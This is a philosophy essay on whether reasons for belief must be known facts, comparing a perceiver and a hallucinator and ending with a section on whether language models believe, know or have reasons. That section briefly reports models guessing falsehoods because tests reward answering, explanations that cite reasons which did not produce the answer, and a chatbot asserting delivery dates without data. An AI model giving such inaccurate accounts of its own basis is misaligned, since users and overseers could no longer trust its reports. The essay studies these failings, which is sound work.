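Littlejohn argues for such a condition with a case like hers. Agnes is in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the experiences of a pleasant life. It seems to her that her brother is crossing the stage at his graduation, and she smiles. By chance, he really is crossing it at that moment. Littlejohn says that Agnes is happy because she *believes* that her brother is graduating, but that his graduating is not her reason for being happy, since she is too cut off from the fact to respond to it. He thinks that nothing is her reason, although plenty of things explain her happiness.

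On Littlejohn's account, a fact can guide a person only if she has a non-accidental connection to it, the authority to rely on it in her reasoning, and the concepts to grasp it. Knowledge provides all three, but he argues that seeing doesn't. For example, a thief knocks over a bucket labelled "diamonds" that holds hundreds of fakes and, unknown to its owner, one real diamond. She grabs the real one. She sees a diamond, and it looks to her as diamonds do, but the fact that it is a diamond can't guide her, because the fakes look the same and she hasn't recognized it as real.

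This creates a problem for McDowell. When Henry looks at the one real barn among the façades, his eyes connect him to it just as they would in an ordinary district. If that connection settles what reasons he has, he has the same reason as someone who knows she is looking at a barn. McDowell responds that Henry doesn't see *that* it is a barn. But façades that Henry isn't looking at make no difference to what is in view, so "seeing that" must require more than vision. Littlejohn thinks it requires knowledge.

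He also argues against the statist assumption in premise 2, that reasons are mental states. Suppose Agnes is angry because her upstairs neighbours have kept a parcel of wine that was meant for her. She is angry about what they did, not about her belief that they did it. She wants them to hand over the wine, and would be no happier if she stopped believing that they had it. Their keeping the wine can also be her reason for believing that she ought to complain, so that reason isn't a mental state either.

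This argument is persuasive about beliefs that we infer from other beliefs. It is harder to apply to Nadia's belief about the cup, because Littlejohn holds that we believe such things directly rather than for a reason. His answer to the objection is therefore more radical than McDowell's. On his view, neither woman has a reason for believing that a cup is there. But Nadia's knowledge gives her a reason for further beliefs, such as that she has something to drink her coffee from, and Ruth has no such reason.

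### Being in a position to know

It may be too strict to require that a person know a fact to have it as a reason. Silva (2020), in *Possessing reasons*, adapts a counterexample from Errol Lord. You are at dinner in a room with a carpet of coloured squares in four rows. Each row has one square of each of seven colours, two of which are shades of blue, so there are eight blue squares and only four of any other colour. You are looking at the carpet, but the conversation is so gripping that you form no beliefs about its colours. You seem to have good reason to believe that blue is the most common colour, although you don't yet know the facts about the carpet that support this.

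Lord (2013), in *The Importance of Being Rational*, requires only that a person be *in a position to know* the fact and be disposed to treat it as a reason. In later work that Silva quotes, he divides the conditions for knowledge into personal and impersonal ones. The personal conditions are that she believes the fact and does so for the right reasons. All the others are impersonal, including the truth of what she believes and a connection to it that isn't accidental. She is in a position to know when all the impersonal conditions hold. Silva attributes a similar view to Sylvan.

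The guest at dinner is in a position to know about the carpet, because she would know if she paid attention. Ruth, by contrast, has the belief, but her connection to the cup is accidental, and no amount of attention to her experience would change that.

Silva thinks that even Lord's condition is too strict. Suppose Henry needs shelter from a storm and there is a barn in front of him, but because of the façades around him, he isn't in a position to know that it is a barn. The barn still seems to give him a reason to run towards it. In another of Silva's examples, psychologists teach you something about the population of Germany and show you what follows from it. Just before you draw the conclusion, they tell you, falsely, that they made up the evidence. You were never going to come to know the conclusion, but for a moment you seem to have had it as a reason.

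He proposes that we possess a fact when we are, or are in a position to be, *aware* of it. Awareness requires a representation of the fact that is accurate, and not by accident, but it doesn't always amount to knowledge. It is hard to define "accident" so that Agnes lacks awareness and Henry has it. On one definition Silva considers, a representation is accurate by accident if it could easily have been false. That seems to rule out awareness for Henry too, unless we ignore the façades he might have looked at instead.

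We can reply to the objection without settling which account of possessing a fact is right. Ruth doesn't know about the cup, isn't in a position to know about it, and isn't aware of it in Silva's sense, so on each of these accounts she doesn't possess the fact that the cup is there.

In *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)* (2019), Lord and Sylvan treat believing for a good reason as an achievement, which takes more than believing for some reason that happens to correspond to a good one. Suppose an archer shoots at a target, and one gust blows her arrow off course but another blows it back. She hits the target, but her skill doesn't explain the hit. Similarly, Ruth takes it that a cup is there, and one is, but the fact doesn't explain why she believes it. So, on this view, it isn't enough that Ruth treats the cup's presence as her reason and that its presence is an excellent reason to believe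 a cup is there.

### What happens to the grades

If Nadia's reason is that she sees that a cup is there, nearly everyone who believes something for a reason of this type has knowledge. Logue points out that someone with good but misleading evidence that she took a hallucinogen may not be in a position to know what she sees, but apart from such cases, *k* is 1. Ruth has no reason of this type, so her belief doesn't get that grade, and the knowledge standard hasn't overrated it.

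But the standard is now much less informative about perception. Suppose Nadia sees one cup in bright light and barely recognizes another at dusk. If she sees that each cup is there, both reasons get a grade of 1, although the first seems better. We could still compare how often people looking in each light come to see that a cup is there, but that would grade ways of looking, not the reasons people have once they have looked.

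Susanna Schellenberg's middle view would give the two women some evidence in common. She distinguishes *phenomenal evidence*, which depends on how things seem to a person, from *factive evidence*, which depends on her perceiving what is actually there. Nadia has both. Ruth has only phenomenal evidence because she doesn't perceive the cup, even though it is on her table.

Schellenberg explains this through perceptual capacities, such as the capacity to pick out red things from things of other colours. Nadia and Ruth use the same capacities, but Nadia picks out the cup while Ruth picks out nothing. Since the function of these capacities is to pick out things in our surroundings, Schellenberg thinks using them gives us some evidence even when they fail. Ruth's belief can therefore be reasonable without being as well supported as Nadia's.

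This is an attractive account of the difference between the perceiver and the hallucinator, but the same objection can be raised about the evidence they share. We again have to choose between the wide type and the narrow one, and so between grades of 0.99 and 0. Schellenberg doesn't have to accept either grade, because she explains the force of phenomenal evidence by what our capacities are for rather than by a count of successes, but the knowledge standard needs some such count.

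### Excused, rational or justified?

Ruth seems to be doing nothing wrong in believing what she does. If only Nadia has a good reason, we still need to explain what is right about Ruth's belief. The new evil demon problem raises the same difficulty about people in vats.

Littlejohn gives the most severe answer. He argues that only knowledge is justified, and his argument goes like this:

1. If you justifiably believe one thing, and know that a second follows from it, you can justifiably infer the second.
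2. The best explanation is that a justified belief gives you a reason for further beliefs.
3. A belief can give you a fact as a reason only if you know that fact.
4. So a justified belief must be knowledge.

On this view Ruth's belief isn't justified, and the most she can have is an excuse.

The second step is open to doubt. On the day the rail company's website is wrong, a traveller reads that her train leaves at eight and infers that it leaves before nine. She seems to reason well, although her reason can't be the fact that the train leaves at eight, because it doesn't. Perhaps a good inference passes on whatever justification its premise had, whether or not the premise was known.

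In *Perceptual Reasons*, Comesaña and McGrath challenge the appeal to excuses with the example of Mary, who seems to see a tomato when there isn't one. If she isn't justified in believing that a tomato is there, what attitude should she take? Disbelief would be absurd, and they think suspending judgement would also be clearly worse than believing. Nor does she seem to face a dilemma in which every attitude is wrong. A defender of excuses could insist that she ought to suspend judgement, although nobody could blame her for not doing so. But no sensible person in Mary's position would follow that advice, and it is hard to see what makes it right.

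Lord's answer is more favorable to people who are systematically deceived. He says that being rational means responding correctly to the reasons one has. Deceived people lack some of the reasons that the rest of us have, but they have others, and they can respond to those correctly. Ruth and Nadia can therefore both be rational by responding correctly to different reasons.

Sylvan also distinguishes being rational from being justified. Bernie, the man with the petrol, has no good reason to drink it, but "irrational" is too strong a criticism of him, and it seems too strong for Ruth as well. Sylvan recognizes that this raises the question of why rationality matters if someone can be perfectly rational without having good reasons. He thinks the question is pressing for belief as well as for action, though he also thinks that what it is rational to believe rarely differs from what we have reason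 to believe as much as the practical cases suggest.

On Logue's view, the way things appear to Ruth gives her some justification for believing that a red cup is there, but not enough for knowledge. As with Sam's tomato, the same appearance would also fit a white cup in red light, but Ruth believes that the light is normal, which makes it rational for her to believe that there is a red one. This fits the thought that Ruth is reasonable but worse placed than Nadia, though it also means that Ruth does have a reason for her belief.

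### The fact that it looks that way

It looks to Ruth as if a red cup is on the table, and she can know this fact about how things look even while she hallucinates. So even Williamson and Littlejohn can allow that she has it as a reason. A factualist can still use this fact to explain why Ruth is rational.

The fact that certain experiences go with tomatoes may not be a strong reason to believe that a tomato is there. Comesaña and McGrath compare it with passing a man named Ted on your way to work every day. Whenever you see him, you are seeing someone called Ted, but this gives you no reason to think that Ted is his name. Likewise, they argue, the fact about tomatoes by itself gives nobody a reason to believe that a tomato is there. It would become a strong reason if the person also had good grounds to trust her experiences, but we don't ordinarily think about such grounds when we look at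 a tomato.

It is also doubtful that Ruth bases her belief on how things look to her, since she attends to the table instead. The fact about how things look may be a reason she has, but not the reason for which she believes. If so, a high grade for that fact doesn't show that she has a good *ground*, since a ground has to be what her belief is based on. This protects the knowledge standard, but it treats Ruth like Miss Not, the juror who had good evidence but didn't base her belief on it. The comparison seems unfair to Ruth, who formed her belief just as sensible people do.

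The protection also disappears if we change the case slightly. Suppose that Ruth, being unusually careful, notices that it looks as if a red cup is there, reflects that her eyes have always been reliable, and concludes that one is there. Now she does base her belief on how things look. In ordinary conditions, people who reason like this usually gain knowledge, so the standard gives her reason a high grade, whatever theory we hold about what Nadia sees. But it is now less plausible to say that Ruth has no good ground. She relies on something that she knows and has good reason to trust, as the traveller did with the website. It is natural to say that her ground was good but failed to give her knowledge in this case.

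### Reasons that are false

Comesaña and McGrath think that reasons need not be facts. They claim that Mary's belief that a tomato is in front of her is equally justified, and has the same basis, whether she sees a tomato or hallucinates one. That basis can't be that she sees a tomato, or that one is there, because neither is true when she hallucinates. Nor can it be that something in front of her looks like a tomato, since there may be nothing there. If her reason has to be a fact, only facts about her experience are left, and Comesaña and McGrath have just argued that those are too weak. They conclude that her reason concerns the world outside her and can be false.

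A disjunctivist will reject the claim that the basis is the same, and Littlejohn will reject the claim about justification too. He argues that a reason can't be false. If you went to the shop for the reason that you were out of gin, then you went *because* you were out of gin, and that can't be true if there was gin in the cupboard. The same test rules out some truths as reasons. A cup is on Ruth's table, but that isn't why she believes one is there. Comesaña and McGrath could reply that her taking something to be so explains her belief, and that what she takes to be so can be a reason even if it is false.

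They allow a false proposition to be a reason only if the person is justified in believing it. In a simple case, they think, Mary's most basic reason is that *this looks like a tomato*. They take this to be a claim about the thing in front of her, not about her mind, just as "petrol looks like water" is a claim about petrol. This reason, together with what she knows about how tomatoes look, supports her belief that a tomato is there.

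When Mary hallucinates, however, "this" doesn't refer to anything, so it is unclear what proposition could be her reason. One option is to say that she has the same thought, with the same content, as when she sees a tomato. Another is to say that the content has a gap where the tomato should be but supports her belief just as strongly. Comesaña and McGrath point out that thoughts about people who never existed can be well justified. They also consider the view that reasons are types of thought rather than propositions, so that Mary has the same reason whether or not her thought picks out an object.

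They define a bad case as one in which the belief is false, so they give no verdict on a hallucination that matches the scene, but what they say implies one. Ruth's thought "this looks like a red cup" probably still fails to refer, because nothing connects it to the cup on her table. The more general proposition that something in front of her looks like a red cup is true, and it would be false if the table were empty. But its truth makes no difference to her justification, which depends on whether she is justified in believing the proposition. She is as justified in believing it with the cup there as she would be without it.

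On their view, Ruth either shares Nadia's reason or has one that is just as strong. If we grade both by the wide type, each gets 0.99. A defender of the knowledge standard can accept that result, because on this view Ruth does have a good ground.

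## Could the hallucinator have a good reason after all?

If Ruth shares Nadia's reason, both women get a high grade, and the objection has to rely on its sixth premise, that Ruth has no good ground. A defender of the knowledge standard can deny this premise by saying that Ruth relied on something good that failed her this once, as the rail company's website failed the traveller. But the website gets its grade because it is usually right, and a brain that makes up a cup seems to have no such record. So the defender needs to explain what is good about Ruth's basis for her belief.

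### Working properly and still failing

On Simion's view, a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working capacity whose function is to produce knowledge. A capacity has this function if it has produced knowledge in the past, doing so brought an epistemic benefit, and that benefit helps explain why the capacity still exists. The capacity should reliably produce knowledge in normal conditions, which are conditions like those in which it was selected.

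The heart that pumps orange juice works properly without fulfilling its function. Jack Lyons gives another example, an animal bleeding to death whose healthy heart has no blood left to pump. Simion also imagines a stabbed heart that fulfills its function without working properly, because blood keeps moving only thanks to a lucky magnetic field. There are similar cases in perception.

| | Produces knowledge | Fails to produce knowledge |
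|---|---|---|
| Works properly | Nadia sees a cup and knows that it is there | A healthy brain in a vat believes that a cup is there |
| Malfunctions | A short-sighted man still recognizes his wife across a room | Ruth's feverish visual system gives her an experience of a cup |

Simion thinks that the healthy brain's belief is justified, because the brain responds to its inputs just as it would in an ordinary kitchen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more realistic example. Someone who grew up among beech trees can recognize them by sight. She unknowingly moves to a place with only elms, which look the same to her, and she believes that the tree in front of her is a beech. She is wrong, but her eyes and judgement are fine. The example is a problem for Lisa Miracchi's view that a belief is justified only if the ability behind it is likely to give the person knowledge in her actual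 surroundings. Simion can say that the belief is justified because the woman's ability is working properly, even though she is in the wrong place for it.

This is a good reply to the objection for people who are healthy but deceived. Their experiences come from a capacity that usually produces knowledge in normal conditions, so it seems reasonable to grade their reasons accordingly.

### Which part of Ruth is malfunctioning?

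But Ruth isn't healthy. If her visual system is the capacity behind her belief, it is malfunctioning and her belief is unjustified. Simion would then agree with the objector about Ruth and disagree only about the brain in the vat.

The real cup on the table doesn't give Ruth a good reason. Simion says that the function of vision is to produce knowledge, and Ruth doesn't know that the cup is there. If the function were just to produce true beliefs, her visual system would have fulfilled it by luck, like the stabbed heart in the magnetic field.

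We can extend Simion's account to Ruth by dividing perception into two stages, one that produces experiences and one that turns experiences into beliefs. Ruth's fever has damaged only the first. At the second, she forms a belief as any sensible person would from a clear experience of a cup. The example of the bleeding animal supports this division, because the cause of the failure is inside the animal's body but outside its heart. The division also fits Simion's account of evidence, on which even a recently envatted brain has evidence for a tree when it has an experience of one. Such evidence is the proper input to belief formation, and Ruth's belief has the same kind of input.

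Someone might object that the two stages share a single function, because our ancestors benefited from finding out what was around them, and turning experiences into beliefs would not have helped with that unless the experiences responded to the surroundings. But a part can have its own function even if it is useless without another part. A heart is useless without arteries, and we don't say that it is malfunctioning when an artery is blocked. We also distinguish the two stages in ordinary life. If Ruth's fever had made her believe that the cup was giving her orders, we would worry about her judgement as well as her eyesight.

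So appealing to functions makes the choice of type less arbitrary for healthy people, but it doesn't settle how to grade Ruth's reason. If we consider only the second stage, she belongs with everyone who takes a clear experience of a cup at face value, and her reason's grade is 0.99, as it was under the wide type. The grade is 0 if we consider the whole visual system, because she then belongs with the people whose systems have broken down.

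Even a healthy brain in a vat has lost its eyes, so perhaps it has also lost the ability to find things out by looking. Similarly, a gymnast who loses a leg can no longer do a backflip, however good the conditions. If so, the brain's beliefs don't come from a working ability in bad conditions.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Silva's theory avoids this problem. The injured gymnast still knows *how* to do a backflip. Silva suggests that a belief is justified if it comes from using one's knowledge of how to find things out, as long as one isn't justified in thinking that this won't work in the circumstances. Ruth knows how to find out what is on a table, and she used that knowledge when she looked. She got the wrong sort of result, as a good baker might with dead yeast. If her doctor had warned her, her belief would not have been justified, because she would have been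 justified in thinking that looking might not work.

Silva's theory implies that Ruth's belief is justified without settling which part of her brain is at fault. But it counts so many honest mistakes as justified beliefs that it may leave little use for the idea of an excuse. Philosophers who think Ruth has only an excuse will think the theory wrongly counts that excuse as a justification.

### Could someone just like Ruth have known?

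In *Justified Judging* (2007), Alexander Bird instead holds that a judgement is justified if and only if the reason for any failure to know lies outside the person's mental states. Her judgement is justified if she would know in some possible situation where her earlier mental states and her way of forming judgements are the same, even if everything else is different.

Ruth's fever isn't a mental state, so we can imagine her with the same experience and habits of thought but with a working visual system and a cup that she sees. In that case, she knows that the cup is there. So on Bird's view, her belief when she hallucinates seems justified too, even though part of her brain is malfunctioning. Bird separates failures that we can blame on the believer's mind from those that come from bad luck, and he can treat Ruth's fever as bad luck.

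Bird also requires the same way of forming judgements, and if that includes how the experience arises, Ruth may have no counterpart who knows. And if seeing that a cup is there is itself a mental state, as Williamson thinks, nobody who sees the cup can share all of Ruth's mental states. So Ruth gets the favourable result only if we compare just the states that a perceiver and a hallucinator can have in common, and treat the process of forming her judgement as starting from her experience.

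#### Venus and the barking dog

Jonathan Ichikawa has a counterexample to Bird's view. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. Suppose a man knows that Hesperus is Venus, but misleading evidence justifies him in believing that Hesperus isn't Phosphorus. He concludes that Phosphorus isn't Venus, and this belief seems justified too. But many philosophers think that what we are thinking about depends partly on our surroundings. If they are right, anyone with exactly this man's mental states is using both names for Venus, so nobody with those mental states could know that Phosphorus isn't Venus. Bird's account then wrongly implies that the man's belief is unjustified.

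An example of Williamson's raises the same difficulty for hallucination. You seem to see and hear a dog barking, and you reason, "That dog is barking, so a dog is barking." But you are having an illusion, and there is no dog for "that dog" to refer to. Anyone with the same mental states would also fail to think of a particular dog, so she couldn't know the conclusion by this reasoning, yet your belief still seems reasonable.

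Ruth could reason in a similar way: "That cup is red, so there is something red on the table." But "that cup" probably fails to refer, just as "this" did in her thought that this looks like a red cup. Her belief would then be unjustified on Bird's view. Yet if she had moved directly from her experience to the belief that there is a red cup on the table, Bird could have said she was justified. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in her reasoning determines whether she is justified.

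#### Ichikawa's duplicates and the random pill

Ichikawa (2014), in *Justification is potential knowledge*, replaces sameness of mental states with sameness of the relevant intrinsic features, which seem to be something like brain states. On his account, a person's belief is justified if and only if she could have a counterpart who shares these features and whose corresponding belief is knowledge. This avoids the problem about Venus, because the man could have a counterpart with the same brain states who lives where "Phosphorus" names another planet and who knows what he himself expresses by "Phosphorus isn't Venus." Ruth could likewise have a counterpart who is looking at a real cup, so her belief is justified, as are the beliefs of the nine people whose tables are empty.

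This assumes that the inactive parts of Ruth's visual system don't count as relevant. If they do, nobody who sees normally is just like her. Ichikawa has to exclude them, just as he has to exclude the missing body of a brain in a vat.

The woman who took the random pill is a more serious problem. The pill happened to leave her just like someone who knows there is a ceiling overhead, so on Ichikawa's account her belief is justified, although she seems to deserve no credit for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers limiting the account to when someone has justification *to believe* something, and adding a condition about the past to explain when her belief is actually justified. But a counterpart who knows something must also believe it, so anyone just like her will normally believe it too. The changed account would then imply that we have justification only for what we already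 believe.

These accounts also require only that knowledge be possible, which isn't enough to grade reasons. Suppose someone innocently trusts her horoscope. In some possible world, reliable experts write the horoscopes, and her counterpart learns things from them as we learn train times from a website. By that test, her belief seems as justified as Ruth's. Simion makes the same complaint about Ichikawa's account as about the appeal to excuses. The knowledge standard can again meet the objection, because in ordinary conditions readers of horoscopes hardly ever gain knowledge from them, while people with experiences like Ruth's nearly always do.

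A defender could therefore use Bird's and Ichikawa's idea to explain why Ruth belongs with people who see, and then use k(R) to grade their shared reason. But the woman with the pill would get the same high grade as everyone else who seems to see a ceiling. To give her a lower grade, we have to consider how she came to have her experience.

### Lyons on how hallucinations arise

Lyons thinks this history matters because the justification of a perceptual belief depends on the process that led to it. On this "mixed" view, some hallucinations come from worse processes than others. He rejects both disjunctivism and the traditional view that a hallucinator's belief is just as justified as a perceiver's if their experiences seem the same.

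He compares Macbeth, whose own disturbed mind produces the dagger, with a brain in a vat whose inputs come from outside. The brain may be using the same processes as ordinary sight. If those processes are generally reliable, its belief can be as well justified as a perceiver's, even though it is false. Macbeth's belief may be less justified, because nothing like normal vision produced it. On this view, a single trick by a demon does not weaken a person's justification, though the same process might become unreliable if she were permanently subject to such tricks.

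Hallucinating therefore doesn't in itself make a belief less justified. Lyons supports this with a case in which sight and hearing conflict. You have a clear, unhurried view of an object that looks as if it is on your left, but you also hear it make a faint noise that seems to come from your right, where it actually is. If accurate experiences gave much better justification than inaccurate ones, you ought to trust the faint noise over the clear view, which seems absurd when you have no way of telling that the noise is the accurate one.

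A disjunctivist could answer that the clear view cancels the support the noise would otherwise give. But she then has to explain how an experience that gives little or no support of its own can cancel that support. Illusions are another difficulty for her. In a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, one of two identical parallelograms looks longer and narrower than the other. Someone who has never seen the illusion before seems fully justified in believing that the shapes differ.

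Lyons also criticizes Schellenberg's view that a hallucinator has phenomenal evidence. Schellenberg says we can understand the failures of a perceptual capacity only by reference to its successes. Lyons replies that we can understand what is wrong with a junk car only by reference to a good one, but this doesn't make the junk car good.

He sets aside the idea of an accurate hallucination as controversial, but his view implies that the cup makes no difference to Ruth's justification. Her fever would have led to the same belief by the same process if the table had been empty. Because her own brain produced the experience in an abnormal way, she is more like Macbeth than like the brain in the vat, and her belief is probably less justified than Nadia's. The objector is roughly right about Ruth, but would be wrong to think the same of every hallucinator.

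#### Grading a reason or a process

This raises a question about the knowledge standard itself. Lyons distinguishes theories that evaluate a belief by its basis from theories that evaluate the whole process behind it. He prefers the second kind because people can misuse a good basis. Miss Improper did this, and so does a drunk who guesses his way from two premises to the conclusion they support.

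Henry's barn case shows that the two approaches can disagree even when the believer isn't careless. In his district, his experience is a poor sign of a barn, but he is using the same visual processes that he uses to recognize houses and cars, and they are still very reliable. Lyons thinks Henry's belief is justified, and most people would agree.

The knowledge standard grades what a belief is based on, so it is a theory of the first kind. We could move it closer to the second kind by including the origin of an experience in the type of reason. Reasons from normal vision would then get a high grade even when someone is deceiving the person, and Ruth's reason would get a low one. Her grade would no longer be too high, but it would again depend on something she can't detect.

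It may be better to evaluate Ruth's reason separately from the process behind her belief. We can say that her experience was a good reason, because people who rely on such experiences usually know, but that the process was a bad one. We can then give her reason a high grade without saying that she was as well placed as Nadia. On this view, the grade of a reason is only part of what makes a belief justified.

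We would still have to decide what counts as the process. Lyons thinks it should matter whether a hallucination comes from a ten-millisecond glitch or from widespread brain damage. That seems right, but the glitch could count either as a rare failure of normal vision or as a process of its own. The belief would get a high grade under the first description and a low one under the second, so this is another version of the generality problem.

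### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Ruth has something to go on, but it has no connection with the cup. Two famous examples describe people in the opposite position. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain things. He has no evidence for or against such powers and doesn't know he has one. His clairvoyance makes him believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's example, a surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He accepts these thoughts without knowing about the device or ever checking a thermometer.

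Many philosophers think that neither man's belief is justified. A simple reliabilist has to say that both beliefs are, since they come from reliable processes. The sources of these beliefs also get an excellent grade under the truth standard. Their grade under the knowledge standard depends on whether the two men know. If they do, k is close to 1. If BonJour and Lehrer are right that they don't, k is 0, but in that case we had to decide whether the men know before we could give a grade. Perhaps neither man has a reason at all, just as Jessie had none when a brain lesion made beliefs pop into her head.

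In *Good reasons are apparent to the knowing subject*, Paulson (2023) holds that the reasons that turn a person's true belief into knowledge should be the same ones that make the belief rational for her. Whether it is rational depends on all her evidence. An experience of a palm tree is a good reason to believe that one is there, unless she also has evidence that the area is full of artificial palms. Norman has no comparable experience of the President, so it is hard to see what makes his belief rational.

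#### Would a long record of success help Norman?

Simion says that Norman isn't justified because clairvoyance has no history of producing knowledge, so producing knowledge isn't its function. But suppose Norman has been right about the President every week for twenty years. That should be long enough for his clairvoyance to acquire the function, because Simion doesn't require a history that goes back generations. She allows that a capacity can acquire a function through learning, and that even Swampman, an imaginary adult who comes into existence by accident, can have justified beliefs as soon as he acquires the relevant concepts.

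However, for Norman's clairvoyance to have a function, its successes must also help explain why he still has it. If a harmless growth in his brain keeps it going and would do so however often he was wrong, it has no function, no matter how good its record. But perhaps he acts on his hunches, they turn out well, and this makes him more inclined to trust them. His successes would then help explain why the process continues, and it could acquire a function even if he never thought about how it worked.

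Norman's early beliefs about the President must also have been *knowledge*. If they were only true, even a thousand of them wouldn't give clairvoyance a history of producing knowledge. Sight faces the same problem. The first creatures with eyes had no history of seeing, so their first visual beliefs apparently weren't justified on Simion's view. If knowledge requires justification, those beliefs weren't knowledge either, and sight could never have acquired its function. Simion could say some knowledge came before justification, since she doesn't think justification is part of knowledge. But then Norman's first clairvoyant belief might have been knowledge too.

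Mr Truetemp is a harder case, because his device is an artefact, and Simion thinks that artefacts have functions too. Thermometers have given people knowledge of the temperature for centuries, which is partly why we still make them. If his device shares their function, his very first belief seems justified. Simion could reply that a device that puts thoughts into people's heads is a new kind of thing. But so was the first prosthetic eye of the sort Lewis imagined, and its owner would seem to have some justification for believing what it showed her. Surely the important difference is that she has an experience of what is in front of her, while Mr Truetemp just finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees.

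A good ground therefore plausibly requires both a capacity with the right function and something that supports the belief from the person's own point of view. The second requirement needn't be very demanding. A small child who sees milk in the fridge has a good ground for believing it is there, even if she couldn't defend her belief. Norman would have a good ground if he remembered his twenty years of successful hunches, but that ground would be his record, not his clairvoyance. Ruth's experience gives her the support that Norman lacks. Her difficulty is the fever, which would be just as much of a problem if her flatmate had put the cup away.

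## Can an AI system have reasons of this kind?

Norman is reliably right but has nothing that supports his beliefs from his own point of view. A large language model can look similar. It is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and chatbots use such programs to answer questions, often correctly.

To apply k(R) to a language model, we need something in the model that counts as believing some claim p, something that counts as its basis for believing p, and the possibility that the belief is knowledge. A model that can't believe anything has no score, rather than a score of 0, because there are no beliefs to count.

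### Does a language model believe anything?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that transformers, the networks behind most language models, record which words tend to occur together and don't represent the things those words refer to. A model places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words appear in the same texts. Where the training text has little on a subject, the network continues the pattern with something plausible. A high probability for the next word shows that such sequences are common, not that the model is confident of a fact. If they are right, a language model has no reasons for belief.

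Ackermann and Emanuilov argue against OpenAI's suggestion that models state falsehoods because tests penalize "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, and so reward guessing. They reply that a transformer can't really decline to answer, since all it does is compute the next word. In their experiments, false answers stopped only when they added an external checker. But the checker's success doesn't show what the network itself represents. Models can also learn to decline. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told four small models to reply "I don't know" if the passages they received didn't contain the answer, and the models did so for between 15 and 52 per cent of questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this another learned pattern of words, but if the pattern depends on whether the evidence is there, it serves some of the same function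 as a judgement that the evidence is missing.

Other philosophers define belief by what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers "language agents," which use a language model to keep written records of what they observe and to make plans based on those records. If an agent has recorded that a shop closes at six, and sets out at five because of that record, the record plays much the same part as a belief. The paper concludes that a wide range of theories of belief imply that these agents have beliefs. That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a model that keeps no records.

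*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether we can predict a model's outputs by supposing that it has beliefs. It finds the supposition useful, at least for single decisions, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the model believes anything. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's probabilities as degrees of belief, and its results are more mixed. Models were confident and accurate when given evidence that answered the question. They became less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference. They also responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, but people have similar failings and still have beliefs.

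*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes the middle position that models have rich internal representations but no unified beliefs, so we should use "belief" only for a carefully specified role. That seems sensible, and a modest role is enough for grading reasons. We could count a model as believing p if it answers p however we word the question, uses p to work out other answers, and gives up p when given good evidence against it. Some models will meet these conditions for some claims and not for others.

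### Could its answers be knowledge?

Angjelin Hila accepts in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models can be reliable, but denies that they have knowledge in the full, reflective sense. Reflective knowledge requires a person to understand why a claim counts as true or, failing that, to check how reliable her sources are. Hila argues that models do neither, and that they pass on information people have already justified.

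This requirement is demanding. The small child who sees milk in the fridge doesn't understand why her belief counts as true, and she has never checked her eyesight. If she still knows the milk is there, a model's lack of reflection isn't enough to show that it lacks knowledge. Someone who reserves "knowledge" for the reflective kind can still apply the standard, but has to give a low grade to most of what people see and hear.

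*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that even an ideal language model produces propositions and not observations, so improving the model adds no evidence. This is right about a model working alone. But people also gain knowledge without making new observations, as Klaus does when he infers from Hiltrud's snoring that she is asleep. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that imitates the steps people take to think through a problem is reasoning, because the process can produce new information. If so, a model that already had some knowledge might extend it by inference.

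### What would its basis be?

A model can use a passage only if the passage is in the text it receives. A document that no search has retrieved is like the photograph in the drawer that Ruth never opened. Whether the model used a passage it received depends on whether the passage helped cause its answer. Researchers can test this more easily than they could with Ruth, because they can remove or change the passage, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes.

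This makes it possible to test faithfulness, the match between the reasons an AI system gives for an answer and what produced it. One measure in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) compares how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer with how often the model's explanation includes that concept as a reason. An explanation is unfaithful if it includes as reasons concepts that didn't affect the answer or leaves out ones that did.

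But an input can affect a model's answer without the answer being based on it. If a stray comma changes the answer, the comma isn't the model's reason, just as the wilted lettuce wasn't Wilt's reason for his prediction about the Patriots. We can adopt Turri's remedy and require that the input's influence manifest a general ability, such as finding answers in many kinds of passages.

### What users can learn from it

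If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, we can still grade the beliefs of people who rely on a model. The rail company's website has no beliefs either, but it is an excellent reason to believe that a train leaves at eight. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly denies that models have beliefs but treats their outputs as claims to knowledge, which we can assess. A chatbot that outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without any tracking data makes an unjustified claim, whatever is happening inside it.

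Suppose that one shop's chatbot looks up each parcel, and that 95 per cent of the customers who believe its answers come to know when their parcel will arrive, while the other 5 per cent are wrong. A second shop's chatbot has no tracking data and tells everyone "tomorrow," which is true for 97 per cent of parcels. It would have given the same answer for a delayed parcel, so its customers don't seem to know when theirs will arrive. Whether or not either chatbot believes anything, the second is the better source on the truth standard, by 0.97 to 0.95, and the first is better on the knowledge standard, by 0.95 to 0.

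The grade also depends on what the user does with the answer. If she follows a citation and finds a passage that supports the claim, she can base her belief on the passage. She may then know the answer even if the model never used that passage.

Many users won't check the answers they get. Hila worries that people who accept reliable answers without understanding them end up with beliefs that are less justified. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that greater accuracy can encourage blind trust, which they call the "accuracy paradox." The knowledge standard reflects any false beliefs that result, but if users still count as knowing, it doesn't reflect their loss of understanding.

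### Two senses of "hallucination"

Ruth's hallucination is an experience, but in AI a "hallucination" is usually a false or unsupported output. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects conflicting definitions. Some require the output to be incorrect, while others require only that it misrepresent its source.

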